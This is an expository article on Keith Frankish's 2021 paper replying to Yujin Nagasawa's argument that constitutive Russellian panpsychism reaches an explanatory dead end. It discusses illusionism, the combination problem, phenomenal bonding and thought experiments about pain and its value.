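# Keith Frankish's "Panpsychism and the Depsychologization of Consciousness"

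## The 2021 symposium and Nagasawa's case against panpsychism

The philosopher Keith Frankish published "Panpsychism and the Depsychologization of Consciousness" in the Supplementary Volume of the Aristotelian Society in 2021. Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is fundamental and exists throughout nature, including in the smallest physical things. The paper replies to Yujin Nagasawa's *A Panpsychist Dead End* (2021) as part of a symposium, a pair of papers in which one philosopher answers another.

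The symposium was part of the 95th Joint Session of the Aristotelian Society and the Mind Association, an annual British philosophy conference, on 16–18 July 2021. The University of Hertfordshire hosted it, but the Aristotelian Society announced that the meeting would take place online because of doubts about travel and large gatherings, with the symposia live over Zoom. Nagasawa was then a professor of the philosophy of religion at Birmingham.

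Frankish, then an honorary reader at Sheffield, is a leading defender of illusionism about consciousness. As he explains in *The ethical implications of illusionism* (2024), illusionists accept that consciousness exists. They hold that experiences are real but functional, meaning that what makes a state an experience is what it does in the mind. They also hold that introspection misrepresents experiences as having phenomenal properties, the qualities of feel that philosophers have traditionally thought make them conscious.

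That makes him an opponent of panpsychism, though an unusually sympathetic one. In the conference abstracts for *Symposium I* (Nagasawa and Frankish 2021), Frankish calls panpsychism "a good answer to a bad question" and grants that Nagasawa has found a seemingly intractable problem for it. His own objection is that panpsychists separate consciousness from psychology at the outset.

### The hard problem and the two concepts of mind

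The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why experience accompanies physical processes at all. The name comes from David Chalmers, who in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) set it apart from what he called the easy problems: how a brain discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, reports on its own states, or switches between sleep and waking. These are easy only in the sense that everyone knows what a solution would look like. Each concerns a function, and to explain a function one finds the mechanism that performs it. (Chalmers thought the details might take a century or two.)

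Experience seems different, and Chalmers uses a comparison to explain why. Suppose a biologist has explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information. Someone who objects that she has not explained how DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene", since a gene is just something that stores and transmits that information. Now suppose a neuroscientist has explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information about a red light, and someone objects that she has not explained why seeing it feels like anything. Chalmers thinks this objection involves no such mistake, because the question remains open even after all the functions have been explained.

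This rests on a distinction Chalmers drew at length in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) between our two concepts of mind, the phenomenal and the psychological. On the phenomenal concept, a mental state is one that feels a certain way to its subject. On the psychological concept, it is one that plays the right part in causing and explaining behaviour, whether or not it feels like anything. Sensation is a mostly phenomenal notion, while learning is mostly psychological, since a creature learns if it adapts its behaviour suitably to its surroundings.

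The word "pain" can refer to a particular unpleasant quality, the hurting, or to the sort of state that bodily damage tends to produce and that tends to make a creature pull away from whatever is damaging it. People seldom separate the two because they usually occur together, but ordinary usage supports both meanings. Most people would hesitate to say that a system was in pain if it had a state that played this whole causal role but felt no hurting. Yet they also speak of a pain that lasted all day, including the hours when the sufferer did not notice it. Chalmers sees little point in deciding which meaning is the real one. He prefers to call the quality "phenomenal pain" and the causal state "psychological pain."

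He says the distinction is between concepts, and he allows that every phenomenal state may turn out to be a psychological state as well. But he rejects defining the phenomenal in functional terms at the outset, because that would eliminate the hard problem by stipulation. In this debate, phenomenal consciousness means experience conceived as what it is like for the subject, apart from anything the experience does. Frankish calls this way of conceiving of consciousness depsychologization.

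### From common sense to constitutive Russellian panpsychism

Panpsychists try to explain human experience in terms of simpler experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Panpsychism* points out that a panpsychist need not hold that a rock has a mind, only that its fundamental parts have experience, and that hardly anyone now thinks particles have thoughts. An electron would have only some extremely basic kind of experience.

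Nagasawa argues against one version, constitutive Russellian panpsychism, which he considers arguably the most promising. To recall its appeal, he builds it from common sense in three steps. We can picture reality as a square, with large things in the top half and tiny things in the bottom half, material things on the left and experiences on the right. Someone with ordinary opinions would put brains and tables in the top left, pains and sensations of red in the top right, and particles in the bottom left. They would leave the bottom right, the quarter for the experiences of tiny things, empty.

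The panpsychist fills it for the sake of continuity, so that experience no longer has to begin in one small region of the universe at one late date. Nagasawa adds an evolutionary version of this argument. Darwin held that complex organs arise through numerous slight modifications, and Nagasawa finds it hard to see how full-blown experience could arise that way in a world that previously had none. This seems the weakest of his reasons, since wings evolved in a world that previously had no wings. The argument needs the further assumption, spelled out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that evolution reshapes existing properties and cannot produce entirely novel ones. Experience looks entirely novel largely because one has already defined it apart from everything it does.

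Attributing experience to particles also gives the panpsychist more to explain, because experience is now unexplained in the particle as well as in the brain. The panpsychist therefore supposes that micro-experiences (the experiences of particles) make up macro-experiences (those of whole beings such as humans), much as particles make up brains. This is the constitutive part of the view. "Make up" here means that macro-experiences consist in micro-experiences and are not a further thing caused by them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a party at Bill's house consists in Bill and his friends dancing and drinking, and their dancing does not cause the party as some additional thing. If human experience consists in micro-experiences in the same way, then explaining the micro-experiences also explains human experience.

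Another reason for this move, Nagasawa says, is that it avoids strong emergence, in which something appears that nothing in its basis explains. He quotes the panpsychist Galen Strawson, who calls strong emergence "by definition, a miracle every time it occurs" and thinks that getting experience from wholly unfeeling matter would be as extraordinary as getting space from things with no spatial properties. Getting large experiences from small ones looks less miraculous, since experience is there from the start.

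Panpsychists still have to explain why an electron should have an experience as well as a charge. The Russellian part of the view, which goes back to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), starts from the claim that physicists describe only what electrons do. For example, Philip Goff writes in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* that to know an electron has negative charge is to know that it is disposed to repel some things and attract others. Physicists don't describe what an electron is in itself, which philosophers call its intrinsic nature, or its quiddity. Russellian panpsychists propose that this nature is micro-experience.

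On this proposal, an electron's experience is what does the repelling and attracting, so nobody has to explain how the electron comes to have an experience on top of its physical properties. Nagasawa makes this move to avoid dualism, the view that mind and matter are two fundamentally different kinds of thing. He notes that some philosophers think the Russellian picture is a form of dualism anyway, but sets the dispute aside. Another advantage is that if micro-experiences occupy the roles that physicists describe, they cause whatever particles cause, and human experience, being made of them, gets its causal powers from theirs.

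### Unknown ingredients and an unknown recipe

Constitutive Russellian panpsychism already faced the combination problem, which is to explain how many micro-experiences could make up one macro-experience. Philosophers usually trace it to William James, who in 1890 imagined packing a hundred feelings together as tightly as possible. He argued that each would remain "shut in its own skin", ignorant of the others, and that if a hundred-and-first feeling belonging to the whole group then appeared, it would be a totally new fact. Goff observes that James thought nothing combines, not even hydrogen and oxygen into water, so the worry his modern readers have taken from him is narrower than his own. Chalmers distinguishes versions of the problem for qualities, subjects and structures, and Nagasawa intends his argument to apply to all of them.

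Nagasawa uses the combination problem to argue that we could never find out how panpsychism works, whereas critics generally use it to argue that panpsychism is false. To explain human experience in terms of micro-experience, we would have to say what micro-experiences are, what macro-experiences are, and how an aggregate of micro-experiences yields a macro-experience. He compares these to the ingredients, dish and cooking process of a recipe. We know the dish, because nothing is more directly accessible to us than our own experience, but he claims that we cannot know the ingredients or the cooking process.

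What he calls the ingredient problem concerns what a particle's experience is like. Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot imagine what it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar. But a bat is a fellow mammal with eyes and ears, so we can at least imagine some of its experiences. A particle has no senses or nervous system, and neither physics nor introspection gives us a starting point for imagining its experience.

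A panpsychist might respond by appealing instead to protophenomenal properties, an alternative Chalmers has suggested. These are not themselves experiences but together yield experience. On this view there is nothing it is like to be an electron, so the panpsychist doesn't have to say what it is like. Nagasawa accepts that such properties may exist but denies that they help, because we are at least acquainted with one kind of experience, our own, while we know almost nothing about protophenomenal properties except the role the theory gives them. He adds that materialists and traditional dualists are better off in this one respect. They may fail to connect human experience with the brain, but they don't introduce another class of unknown properties that needs explaining.

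Nagasawa thinks it is hopeless to try to work out the ingredients of a macro-experience, because it does not seem to consist of ingredients at all. That is perhaps too strong, since Chalmers remarks that visual and auditory experiences, unlike smells, have a complex combinatorial structure that people can describe. But Nagasawa's point survives, because the parts one finds by attending to a landscape or a chord are patches of colour and notes, which are more human experience. Nobody has shown how to get from those to anything an electron might experience.

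His process problem starts from a tension inside the view. If micro-experiences make up macro-experiences, there must be some structural relation between them. But the Russellian part of the view requires experience to be something over and above structure and relations, since that is what qualifies it to be the intrinsic nature that physics leaves out. A panpsychist could reply that only micro-experiences are free of structure, and that macro-experiences are structured heaps of them. Nagasawa answers that James's hundred feelings count against this, because no arrangement of small experiences results in a larger one.

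James, however, was imagining feelings arranged like objects, side by side in space and acting on one another. So the panpsychist can say that the relation is of some other sort. The requirements on it are now demanding, since it must be constitutive, must not involve strong emergence, and can be neither causal nor spatiotemporal.

### Goff's phenomenal bonding

Goff has a candidate, or at least a name for one. He suggests that there may be a relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding, such that when subjects stand in it, a further subject must exist. He agrees that the mere existence of some conscious subjects never guarantees a further one. We can conceive of seven subjects, each seeing one colour of the spectrum, without an eighth who sees white. Goff thinks we fully grasp what an experience is when we attend to it, so he takes this to be a real possibility and not just a limit of imagination.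 But it does not follow that subjects can never combine, since the parts of a car engine also make an engine only when they stand in the right relations.

Goff admits that we have no transparent grasp of the phenomenal bonding relation, meaning that our concept of it does not reveal its nature. He argues that we should not expect one. Physics yields only mathematical and causal structure. Introspection acquaints each of us with only one conscious subject, and we would need access to at least two to observe how subjects are related as subjects. So if phenomenal bonding exists, we would be ignorant of it. We can still refer to it by its role, and it might turn out to be a relation already familiar from physics, just as a panpsychist might identify charge with a form of consciousness. Goff concedes that this view is "a kind of mysterianism".

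Nagasawa answers that the role description is uninformative. Defining phenomenal bonding as whatever relation makes subjects combine does not explain how they combine, or even give us a basis for speculating about it. He allows that consciousness may be comparable to charge, but finds it extraordinary to say that it is charge, and he finds it just as implausible that phenomenal bonding is causation. He reports these reactions more than he argues for them, and a convinced Russellian will not share them. The more serious objection is that understanding a relation between micro-experiences and macro-experiences requires understanding both, and the ingredient problem rules out understanding the micro-experiences.

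Nagasawa treats phenomenal bonding as a way to save constitutive panpsychism, but Goff uses it to defend an emergentist version, on which micro-experiences intelligibly produce human experience without being all there is to it. Goff distinguishes the two views in the same paper, and says in a footnote that he takes the combination problem to be insoluble for the constitutive view. Other philosophers have argued over whether phenomenal bonding can do more than Goff uses it for. Miller (2017), in *Forming a Positive Concept of the Phenomenal Bonding Relation for Constitutive Panpsychism*, holds that we can form a concept of the relation that goes beyond its role. If he is right, much of Nagasawa's complaint no longer applies. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* (2021) replies to both Goff and Miller and concludes that the proposal fails.

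### The dead end

Neither problem can be solved without first solving the other. Since we cannot inspect micro-experiences, we could learn what they are only by working backwards from human experience, which would require knowing the combining process. That process is unlike any we are familiar with, so we could learn what it is only by comparing micro-experiences with the experience they produce, which would require knowing the micro-experiences. Nagasawa puts this as an equation, *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *y* is a macro-experience, *x* is a micro-experience and *f* is the way an aggregate of micro-experiences yields the macro-experience. We know only *y*. If *y* is 12, for example, *f* may be doubling and *x* may be 6, or *f* may be adding five and *x* may be 7, and so on without end.

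He mentions a further difficulty in a footnote. Acquiring a direct grasp of micro-experience would presumably require being a microscopic subject, and such a subject would no longer have a direct grasp of human experience, so gaining *x* would mean losing *y*.

This kind of circularity is not always fatal. Chemists in the early nineteenth century needed to know how many atoms of each element were in a molecule to work out the atoms' relative weights, but they also needed the weights to work out the numbers. They solved the problem with other evidence, such as the volumes in which gases react. A panpsychist could hope for something similar, but it is hard to say what the other evidence would be. No instrument detects a particle's experience, and on the Russellian view physicists detect only the role that the experience plays. This lack of independent access, more than the circularity, makes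 Nagasawa's argument forceful.

Cosmopsychists reverse panpsychism by holding that the universe as a whole is the fundamental conscious thing and that human experiences are segments of its experience. Nagasawa argues that they face the same two unknowns, because we have no grasp of what the experience of the cosmos is like or of how it divides into ours. He considers the reply that dividing something, unlike building it, requires no structure, but rejects it because one can arrange things by taking away as well as by adding.

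Nagasawa's conclusion is more limited than his title suggests. He accepts that constitutive Russellian panpsychism may be true. Goff may be right that a bonding relation exists, and theoretical considerations might even show that micro-experiences can combine. But Nagasawa denies that we could ever show how they combine, so he thinks the view "cannot be a truly satisfying solution" to the hard problem.

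How much Nagasawa's case should trouble panpsychists depends on why they hold the view. Goff argues for it mainly on grounds of simplicity. He reasons that the only thing we know about the intrinsic nature of matter is that some of it, in us, is conscious, so the simplest guess is that the rest is too. He thinks metaphysicians should ask which view is most likely to be true and put up with the frustration of not understanding how subjects combine. A panpsychist who reasons this way can accept nearly everything Nagasawa says. But anyone who turned to panpsychism because neuroscience had failed to explain why human beings feel anything now has a theory that cannot explain this either.

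## Consciousness without a psychological role

Frankish thinks panpsychists go wrong when they depsychologize consciousness, before they attribute it to particles. Someone who conceives of consciousness as feel and not function has already settled what an explanation of it would have to explain, though they haven't yet made any claim about what exists.

Frankish's essay *The mental life of mountains* (New Humanist, spring 2022) begins by describing the smell of a rose in functional terms. Signals from the nose cause a pattern of brain activity that carries information about roses and produces memories, associations and desires. These causes and effects make the state a smelling of roses rather than, for instance, a feeling of dizziness. Being conscious of the smell can be a matter of function too. A faint scent might remind you of your grandmother's garden without your noticing that you had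 smelt anything. On one functional account, the smell becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts the information widely enough for you to think about it, report it and recall it later.

The depsychologized conception leaves out all of these effects, including the memory of the garden and the remark about it, and keeps only how the rose smells in itself. Writing in 2024, Frankish counts a feature of the brain as functional if it matters because of what it does, however small it is, so even the slightest shift of attention that the smell causes is also left out.

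Panpsychists would mostly accept this as a description of their view. *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?* (Roelofs 2021) defends panpsychism by separating consciousness from intelligence and tying only intelligence to observable behaviour. Scientists can therefore still find out what information a frog or a river takes in, and Roelofs can attribute consciousness to electrons without attributing beliefs and desires to them.

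### The argument in two abstracts

Frankish wrote one abstract for the conference and another for the published paper. His reasoning in them comes to this:

1. The hard problem arises because people depsychologize consciousness.
2. If depsychologized consciousness exists, there is a good case for extending it to particles, as their intrinsic nature.
3. The panpsychist still has to explain human consciousness, and so has to connect consciousness with human psychology again.
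4. The panpsychist cannot do this.
5. So we should go back and question the depsychologized conception.

A dualist might accept that panpsychists fail and conclude only that panpsychism is false. The claim about particles is meant to block this response. If the depsychologized conception leads to panpsychism, then panpsychism's failure counts against that conception. Frankish draws this conclusion explicitly in the New Humanist essay, saying that if the search for a theory of phenomenal consciousness leads us to panpsychism, we should question whether phenomenal consciousness exists.

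If consciousness is a kind of information processing, electrons clearly don't have it. But a thing doesn't have to do anything to have an intrinsic feel; it only has to exist. So once people conceive of consciousness as intrinsic feel, nothing in the concept rules out conscious particles.

That is not yet a reason to attribute consciousness to matter. The positive case relies on continuity and on the idea that physicists leave out what matter is in itself. Pan-dispositionalists reject the second idea because they hold that the causal role of a property such as mass is its whole nature. Goff replies in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* that this view may be circular, since it defines everything in terms of everything else, but he allows that it may still be coherent. So "a good case" seems about right, and a dualist could stop here without accepting panpsychism. She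 would then have her own trouble connecting experience with psychology, because if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, there is nothing left for a non-physical experience to cause.

Frankish describes panpsychism's failure differently in the two abstracts. In the conference version, he says its most serious problem is that it cannot explain why consciousness should matter to us. It leaves consciousness in a "metaphysical limbo" where it has no psychological significance for biological organisms. In the shorter abstract printed with the published paper, he still places consciousness in limbo but no longer mentions organisms or psychological significance. He says instead that it is beyond the reach of science and lacks ethical and personal significance. He is also a little kinder to panpsychism, calling it an elegant solution and omitting the remark about a bad question. Both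 abstracts end by advising us to retrace our steps.

The lack of psychological significance may be the basic complaint, with the others following from it. If how an experience feels makes no difference to what an organism thinks, wants or does, then scientists who study the organism will never need to mention the feel, and it is hard to see why the organism should care about it. This reading goes a little beyond what Frankish wrote.

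### What Nagasawa takes for granted

Frankish welcomes Nagasawa's argument but does not accept how Nagasawa sets it up. The ingredient and process problems leave the panpsychist with two unknowns, the micro-experiences and how they combine. The one known is our own experience, which Nagasawa says we grasp "transparently".

Phenomenal realists typically hold that we are directly acquainted with our experiences and that this acquaintance reveals their essence. Frankish, an illusionist, thinks that we know our experiences only through the brain's monitoring of itself, which misrepresents them. On his view, we have also misdescribed the dish in Nagasawa's cooking analogy, which stands for experience.

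This doesn't help the panpsychist, because it leaves three unknowns instead of two. But it changes how we should interpret the dead end. Nagasawa allows that there may be a recipe we can never discover, whereas an illusionist thinks there is no recipe and so would expect us not to find one.

In the New Humanist essay Frankish also argues that panpsychists can't explain how we would know what our own experiences are like. One part of the brain can monitor another by detecting its physical characteristics and its effects. But how could it detect what the other part is like in itself? If it can't, then perhaps my visual cortex knows what it's like to see red and I don't, which Frankish considers absurd. He expects panpsychists to say that we know the feel of a brain state simply by being in it. His answer is that being in a state is one thing and knowing that you are in it is another. (People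 can have high blood pressure for years without finding out.)

A believer in acquaintance will say that experience is the exception, because being in pain just is being aware of it. That is plausible for people, but it is less useful to someone who thinks electrons have experiences, since presumably no electron judges that it is having one. Even if every experience involves awareness of it, we still need to explain how that awareness leads to judgement.

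### Beyond the reach of science

Frankish wrote in 2024 that if experiences are the intrinsic natures of physical states, they "would have no distinctive effects". They would still have effects on this view, since an electron's experience would do whatever its charge does. But a detector that responds to the charge would respond in the same way if a different experience, or something other than experience, were behind the charge, so a physicist could not tell from the detector's readings which was the case.

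Frankish thinks that it wouldn't help even if neuroscientists found neurons firing when everything known about their chemistry implied that they should be at rest. The neuroscientists would posit a cause and define it by what it did, as scientists do with other things they can't observe. A cause defined that way would not be irreducibly subjective, and the question of whether it felt like anything would remain just as open.

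Goff (2021), in *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to commentators on his work, is more hopeful about such a discovery. He imagines a superintelligence that knows all of fundamental physics and the state of every particle in his brain. If the brain as a whole has causal capacities of its own, the superintelligence will mispredict where some of those particles go next. Goff thinks neuroscientists know too little to rule this out, since each pixel of a functional brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. If these capacities were found at the front of the brain and not the back, he would take this as powerful evidence that consciousness is at the front.

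Such a discovery would be a startling fact about the front of the brain, but it would be evidence about consciousness only if one already believed that consciousness brings such capacities with it, and the experiment would not show that. Goff himself says, in reply to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, that experiments can only establish more correlations between brain activity and experience. Constitutive panpsychists also have no particular reason to expect such a discovery, since on their view human experience gets its powers from the particles.

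Even the correlations between brain activity and experience depend on what people say or on some other outward sign. Researchers scan someone's brain and ask what she is experiencing, and they have to assume that her answer depends on what she feels.

### Two people who say "I am in pain"

The following example is a reconstruction of what it might mean for experience to have no psychological significance. Neither of Frankish's abstracts puts the argument in terms of thoughts or reports.

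Anna and Beth are physically identical, particle for particle. Each burns her hand, snatches it away, and says "I am in pain". But their particles have different intrinsic natures, which make up a searing pain in Anna and something more like the taste of mint in Beth.

Anna would say that she spoke because it hurt. But Beth said the same words as a result of the same events in her nerves, brain and vocal cords, and she felt no pain. A description of what each particle did would explain Beth's words without mentioning what anything felt like. It seems that the same description would explain Anna's words equally well, so her pain isn't needed to explain them. Beth will also insist, as firmly as Anna, that she knows exactly what her pain is like.

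The example of Beth is better for this purpose than the usual one of a zombie, an imagined physical and functional duplicate of a person that lacks phenomenal consciousness. A Russellian panpsychist can object that removing all the experience also removes what does the repelling and attracting, so there would be no working duplicate. Beth avoids this objection because something fills every physical role in her too.

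### How panpsychists can reply

No panpsychist appears to have published a direct reply to Frankish's symposium paper. Goff replied in *Putting Consciousness First* to a different essay by Frankish, about whether qualities such as colours exist anywhere. But panpsychists have answered similar objections from other people.

Panpsychists usually give the answer that Nagasawa credits to Chalmers, that experience causes things by filling the physical roles. Goff gives a similar answer to the physicist Sean Carroll, who worries that treating consciousness as fundamental would require changing well-confirmed physics. On Goff's view, charge is a form of consciousness, so consciousness does whatever charge does. He compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of.

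Goff had already applied this to reports of consciousness in the comments under his blog post *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter?* (2019). A reader, David Nyman, asks how anything outside the physical sequence of events could affect his saying that he is conscious of an apple. Goff replies that the consciousness isn't outside the sequence, because it is the intrinsic nature of some of the brain activity in it.

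This does answer the charge that experience is idle, since Anna's pain helps to move her lips. But it doesn't explain why she says "pain", because in Beth the taste of mint moves them in just the same way. Goff's own comparison illustrates the problem. If you checkmate someone with an ivory bishop, the ivory is involved, since the bishop has to be made of something. But nobody would explain the checkmate by mentioning ivory, because a wooden bishop would have done just as well. A panpsychist can fairly say that no intrinsic nature has more influence than this. That may be true, but most people believe that pain has more influence, and that we complain because it hurts.

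The answer also requires human experience to be made of micro-experience. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff considers the alternative that human experience is something new, produced from the particles by an extra law of nature. He explains that if events among the particles already have sufficient causes among the particles, the new experience has no causal role. Goff doesn't like this result, and in reply to the writer Annaka Harris he says it would be an extreme step to hold that the ideas in his mind play no role in determining what he types. His own solution is a hybrid view in which subjects of experience are new but their experiences are not, so the experiences still get their causal powers from the level of physics.

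Frankish also mentions a possible solution suggested by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch. The evidence that physical events have physical causes may not show that all these causes are microscopic. If so, a human experience could be a physical state of the whole brain with powers of its own. That would give experience a causal role, but the proposal depends on what neuroscientists will find.

### What a thought is about

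Goff's answer did not satisfy Nyman, who compared the brain to a computation that could run on silicon or on light. The steps are the same either way, so nothing in the computation could refer to what it is running on. He argued that, likewise, our words get their meaning from what the parts of our brains do, so they can't refer to what those parts are in themselves.

Goff rejects the assumption behind this, that the content of a thought depends on its function. He holds that thoughts get their content from consciousness. If so, Anna and Beth may not be thinking the same thing, even though they make the same sounds. Anna thinks that she is in pain, while Beth thinks something else, or perhaps nothing definite.

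This is consistent, but it opens a gap between Beth's thoughts and her words. It also starts to look like luck that Anna's words match her thoughts, since she would have said them whatever she was thinking. Nyman similarly complained that any regular relation between inner content and outward expression would be accidental.

This is probably where Goff and Frankish disagree. Frankish assumes that we become aware of our psychological states through functional processes of representation. Goff does not think functional processes are enough for thought, and he relies on this again in his 2021 reply to Frankish. He argues that our minds represent colours as we naively take them to be, even if no such colours exist. On his view, we can't fully describe how a mind represents such a red without describing the red itself, which the language of physics can't do. An illusionist will answer that a brain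 state can represent something because of what the state does, whether or not the thing exists. Someone who shares Goff's theory of thought needn't be persuaded by the case of Anna and Beth, but nothing in Nagasawa's three steps to panpsychism provides that theory.

### Could the feeling explain the flinch?

A panpsychist might instead deny that Anna and Beth are possible. Mørch has defended the view that experiences have causal powers because of how they feel. Pain makes you try to avoid it because it hurts. If that is right, the taste of mint could not have the effects that pain has, and Beth would have to be in pain as well. Most people already believe this about pain, and it is the best available answer to the example.

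The answer works less well for other experiences. It is hard to say what a sensation of blue, by its nature, makes anyone do, so one person's sensations of blue and green might still be the reverse of another's. The answer is even harder to apply to particles. We can see why pain leads to avoidance because we know what pain is like, but we have no idea what an electron's experience is like, so we can't see why it should lead to repulsion. If the particles in Anna's arm already determine how her hand moves, the power of her pain has to match the combined powers of their micro-experiences exactly. To explain that match, one would have to solve the process problem.

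Anyone who gives this answer has already retraced some of the steps that Frankish wants panpsychists to retrace. If pain by its nature makes people try to avoid it, then its feel can't be separated from its psychological function. Mørch can still say that the feel comes first and explains the function, whereas Frankish thinks there is only the function.

Goff has explored a related idea that he calls pan-agentialism, on which even particles have a rudimentary kind of agency. But he tells the philosopher Alyssa Ney that his argument for it applies only to people who already believe in libertarian free will, the kind that is incompatible with determinism. He doesn't argue for that belief, so the argument doesn't help panpsychists who don't hold it.

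### Whether panpsychism has to be testable

Critics of panpsychism often object that we have no evidence of consciousness outside brains. Goff answers that nobody has ever observed consciousness inside a brain either. He argues that if we believed only in what we can observe or what observations support, we would have no reason to believe in consciousness at all. He credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with consistently accepting this conclusion. Goff thinks each of us knows our own consciousness better than anything we know by observation. He argues for panpsychism as the best way to fit this knowledge together with the results of science, and never claims that those results support it by themselves.

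Roelofs agrees that panpsychism is not a scientific hypothesis. Panpsychists and materialists expect all the same public observations, now and for the foreseeable future. So anyone who dismisses panpsychism as unfalsifiable has to dismiss materialism too.

This seems right, but Frankish has a different objection, that panpsychists turn consciousness into something scientists can't study, which is worse than holding an untestable theory about it. If pain is a functional state, researchers can find out what it consists in by tracing its effects on attention, memory and behaviour. They will never refute someone who insists that there is also a private feel, so illusionism is not fully testable either. But illusionists have to explain, in functional terms, why people believe so firmly in the private feel, and they could fail to do so.

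Roelofs makes one exception to the rule that panpsychism and materialism fit the same observations. If panpsychism is true, I should expect to be conscious, whereas materialism gives me no reason to expect it, so the fact that I am conscious favours panpsychism. Roelofs admits that this evidence is odd, because all scientists have it before they study anything and none of them can check anyone else's. Its force depends on whether we grasp our own experience as directly as Nagasawa supposes. An illusionist will say that we actually have a strong conviction that we are conscious, produced by the brain, and that materialists can hope to explain convictions. If Roelofs writes "I am conscious" in a journal, that is a public event, which materialists and panpsychists would expect equally.

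## Why experience would matter to anyone

Frankish's most serious charge is that panpsychists cannot explain why consciousness should matter to us. This could refer to ethical or personal significance. Your toothache has ethical significance if it gives other people a reason to help you, and personal significance if it gives you a reason to care about it. Personal significance doesn't depend on morality, since even someone with no morals would want the dentist to use an anaesthetic. The two kinds of significance are connected, because much of the reason to spare people pain seems to be that it matters so much to them.

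Frankish doesn't argue for the charge in either abstract. His 2024 article contains an argument that supports it, although the article is a defense of illusionism and mentions panpsychists only briefly. His opponents think that if experiences have no phenomenal properties, nothing about them is worth caring about. He replies, in part, that we may never have cared about phenomenal properties. If he is right, panpsychists can't use those properties to explain why experience matters to us.

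### Piotr and his zombie twin

Of his opponents, Frankish answers François Kammerer, a fellow illusionist, at greatest length. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer discusses a thesis he calls Phenomenal Value. It holds that some ordinary phenomenal properties make a situation good or bad in itself, or would do so if anything had them. Illusionists deny that anything has these properties, but the conditional wording lets them accept the thesis. Some philosophers also hold that nothing else has value in itself. An illusionist who agreed with them would have to conclude that nothing matters.

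Kammerer supports Phenomenal Value with the case of Piotr, who has a rare disease. Every night he wakes and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, so intense that he can't move or speak. Then he goes back to sleep, and by morning he has no conscious or unconscious memory of the pain, and his psychological dispositions are unchanged. Nearly everyone still thinks that what Piotr feels makes the hour terrible.

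Piotr has a zombie twin, who functions as he does but feels nothing. Zombie Piotr also spends an hour judging that everything is awful and desperately wanting it to stop, in the functional sense of "judging" and "wanting". Kammerer thinks that this is bad, but finds it hard to believe that it is as bad as Piotr's pain. This is awkward for illusionists, who think that we are all like Zombie Piotr. An illusionist who accepts Phenomenal Value has to say either that the twin's reactions happen to be exactly as bad as Piotr's feeling would be, which Kammerer thinks would be an "amazing coincidence", or that pain is less bad than people suppose, and perhaps that torture and factory farming are too.

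Frankish replies that when he imagines Piotr's pain, he remembers the worst pain he has ever had, pictures Piotr in a state like that or worse, and adds the thought that the state is irreducibly subjective. He compares this to imagining a creature animated by a vital force, where you picture an ordinary animal and add a thought about how it works. But if illusionism is true, the pain he remembered was a functional state, so he has pictured Piotr in the same functional state as zombie Piotr and only added the mistaken thought that it is irreducibly subjective. Zombie Piotr seems better off only because we imagine him differently, from a sketchy list of desires and judgements. The real functional state would be far too complicated to picture.

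Frankish acknowledges that this depends on illusionism being true. A realist thinks the pain she remembers did have a phenomenal feel, so she has imagined exactly what Kammerer asked her to. The reply shows that an illusionist can consistently hold that pain is as bad as everyone thinks, but it gives a panpsychist no reason to change her mind.

### Taking away the reactions

Frankish's other argument should worry her more. Kammerer removed Piotr's outward behaviour and the lasting effects of the pain, but pain also involves many immediate reactions, which are functional. If phenomenal pain is irreducibly subjective, it includes none of these reactions, so we have to remove them too to judge how bad it is by itself.

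So Piotr can't be tense or uncomfortable. Nothing holds his attention, and he can think calmly about pleasant things. He isn't afraid, he doesn't want relief, and he doesn't even believe that he is in pain. Psychologically he is just like someone who is in no pain, and yet he is in agony. Frankish doubts that he can imagine this, and he doesn't find it worse than the reverse case, in which someone has all the reactions of pain but no phenomenal feel.

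This argument requires only that ordinary pain involves functional processes and that phenomenal pain is separate from them, which is the depsychologized conception. It doesn't require illusionism. Frankish notes that Kammerer never says phenomenal pain is irreducibly subjective, so Kammerer may have had a different conception in mind.

Some real cases partly resemble the one Frankish imagines. Some people with brain damage say that they can feel pain but don't mind it, and may even smile when a doctor pricks them. Their pain seems to matter much less. But they still notice and report it, so they have lost less than Frankish imagines taking away, and a realist can say that the damage has also changed how the pain feels.

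The following example, like that of Anna and Beth, is a reconstruction, and it applies the argument to panpsychism. Carl is reading contentedly in a garden. He has a physical duplicate whose micro-experiences make up a searing pain. The duplicate turns the pages, enjoys the sunshine and would refuse a painkiller. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, the duplicate's afternoon is going very badly, even though he would sincerely say he was enjoying it.

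Panpsychists can deny that there are any such people. Roelofs and Kuske (2024) point out in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* that contemporary panpsychists have often been nonreductive functionalists. They hold that what an experience is like depends systematically on how the mind is organised, but doesn't consist in that organisation. On this view, a man who is organised like Carl will feel what Carl feels, so in practice we can go by people's reactions. But this doesn't explain why the feel is what counts. If feel and reactions always go together, our concern for people in pain might be a concern for either, and we imagine Carl's duplicate to find out which.

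### The man who feels bliss

A realist has a better reply, which starts from Kammerer's remark about dislike. Illusionists might propose that Piotr's pain is bad because he dislikes it and wants it to stop. Kammerer suspects that we find this plausible only because we imagine Piotr feeling the dislike. The same goes for everything on Frankish's list. Fear and the longing for relief each have a functional side and, according to the realist, a felt side. Even if Frankish takes away every functional reaction, Piotr will still have the felt fear and the felt longing, which seem enough to make his hour terrible.

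Kammerer adds the case of Andrei, who is physically and functionally identical to Piotr during the attacks but feels only bliss. If pain were bad because of functional dislike, Andrei's nights would be as bad as Piotr's. Kammerer finds this unacceptable, and many readers will agree.

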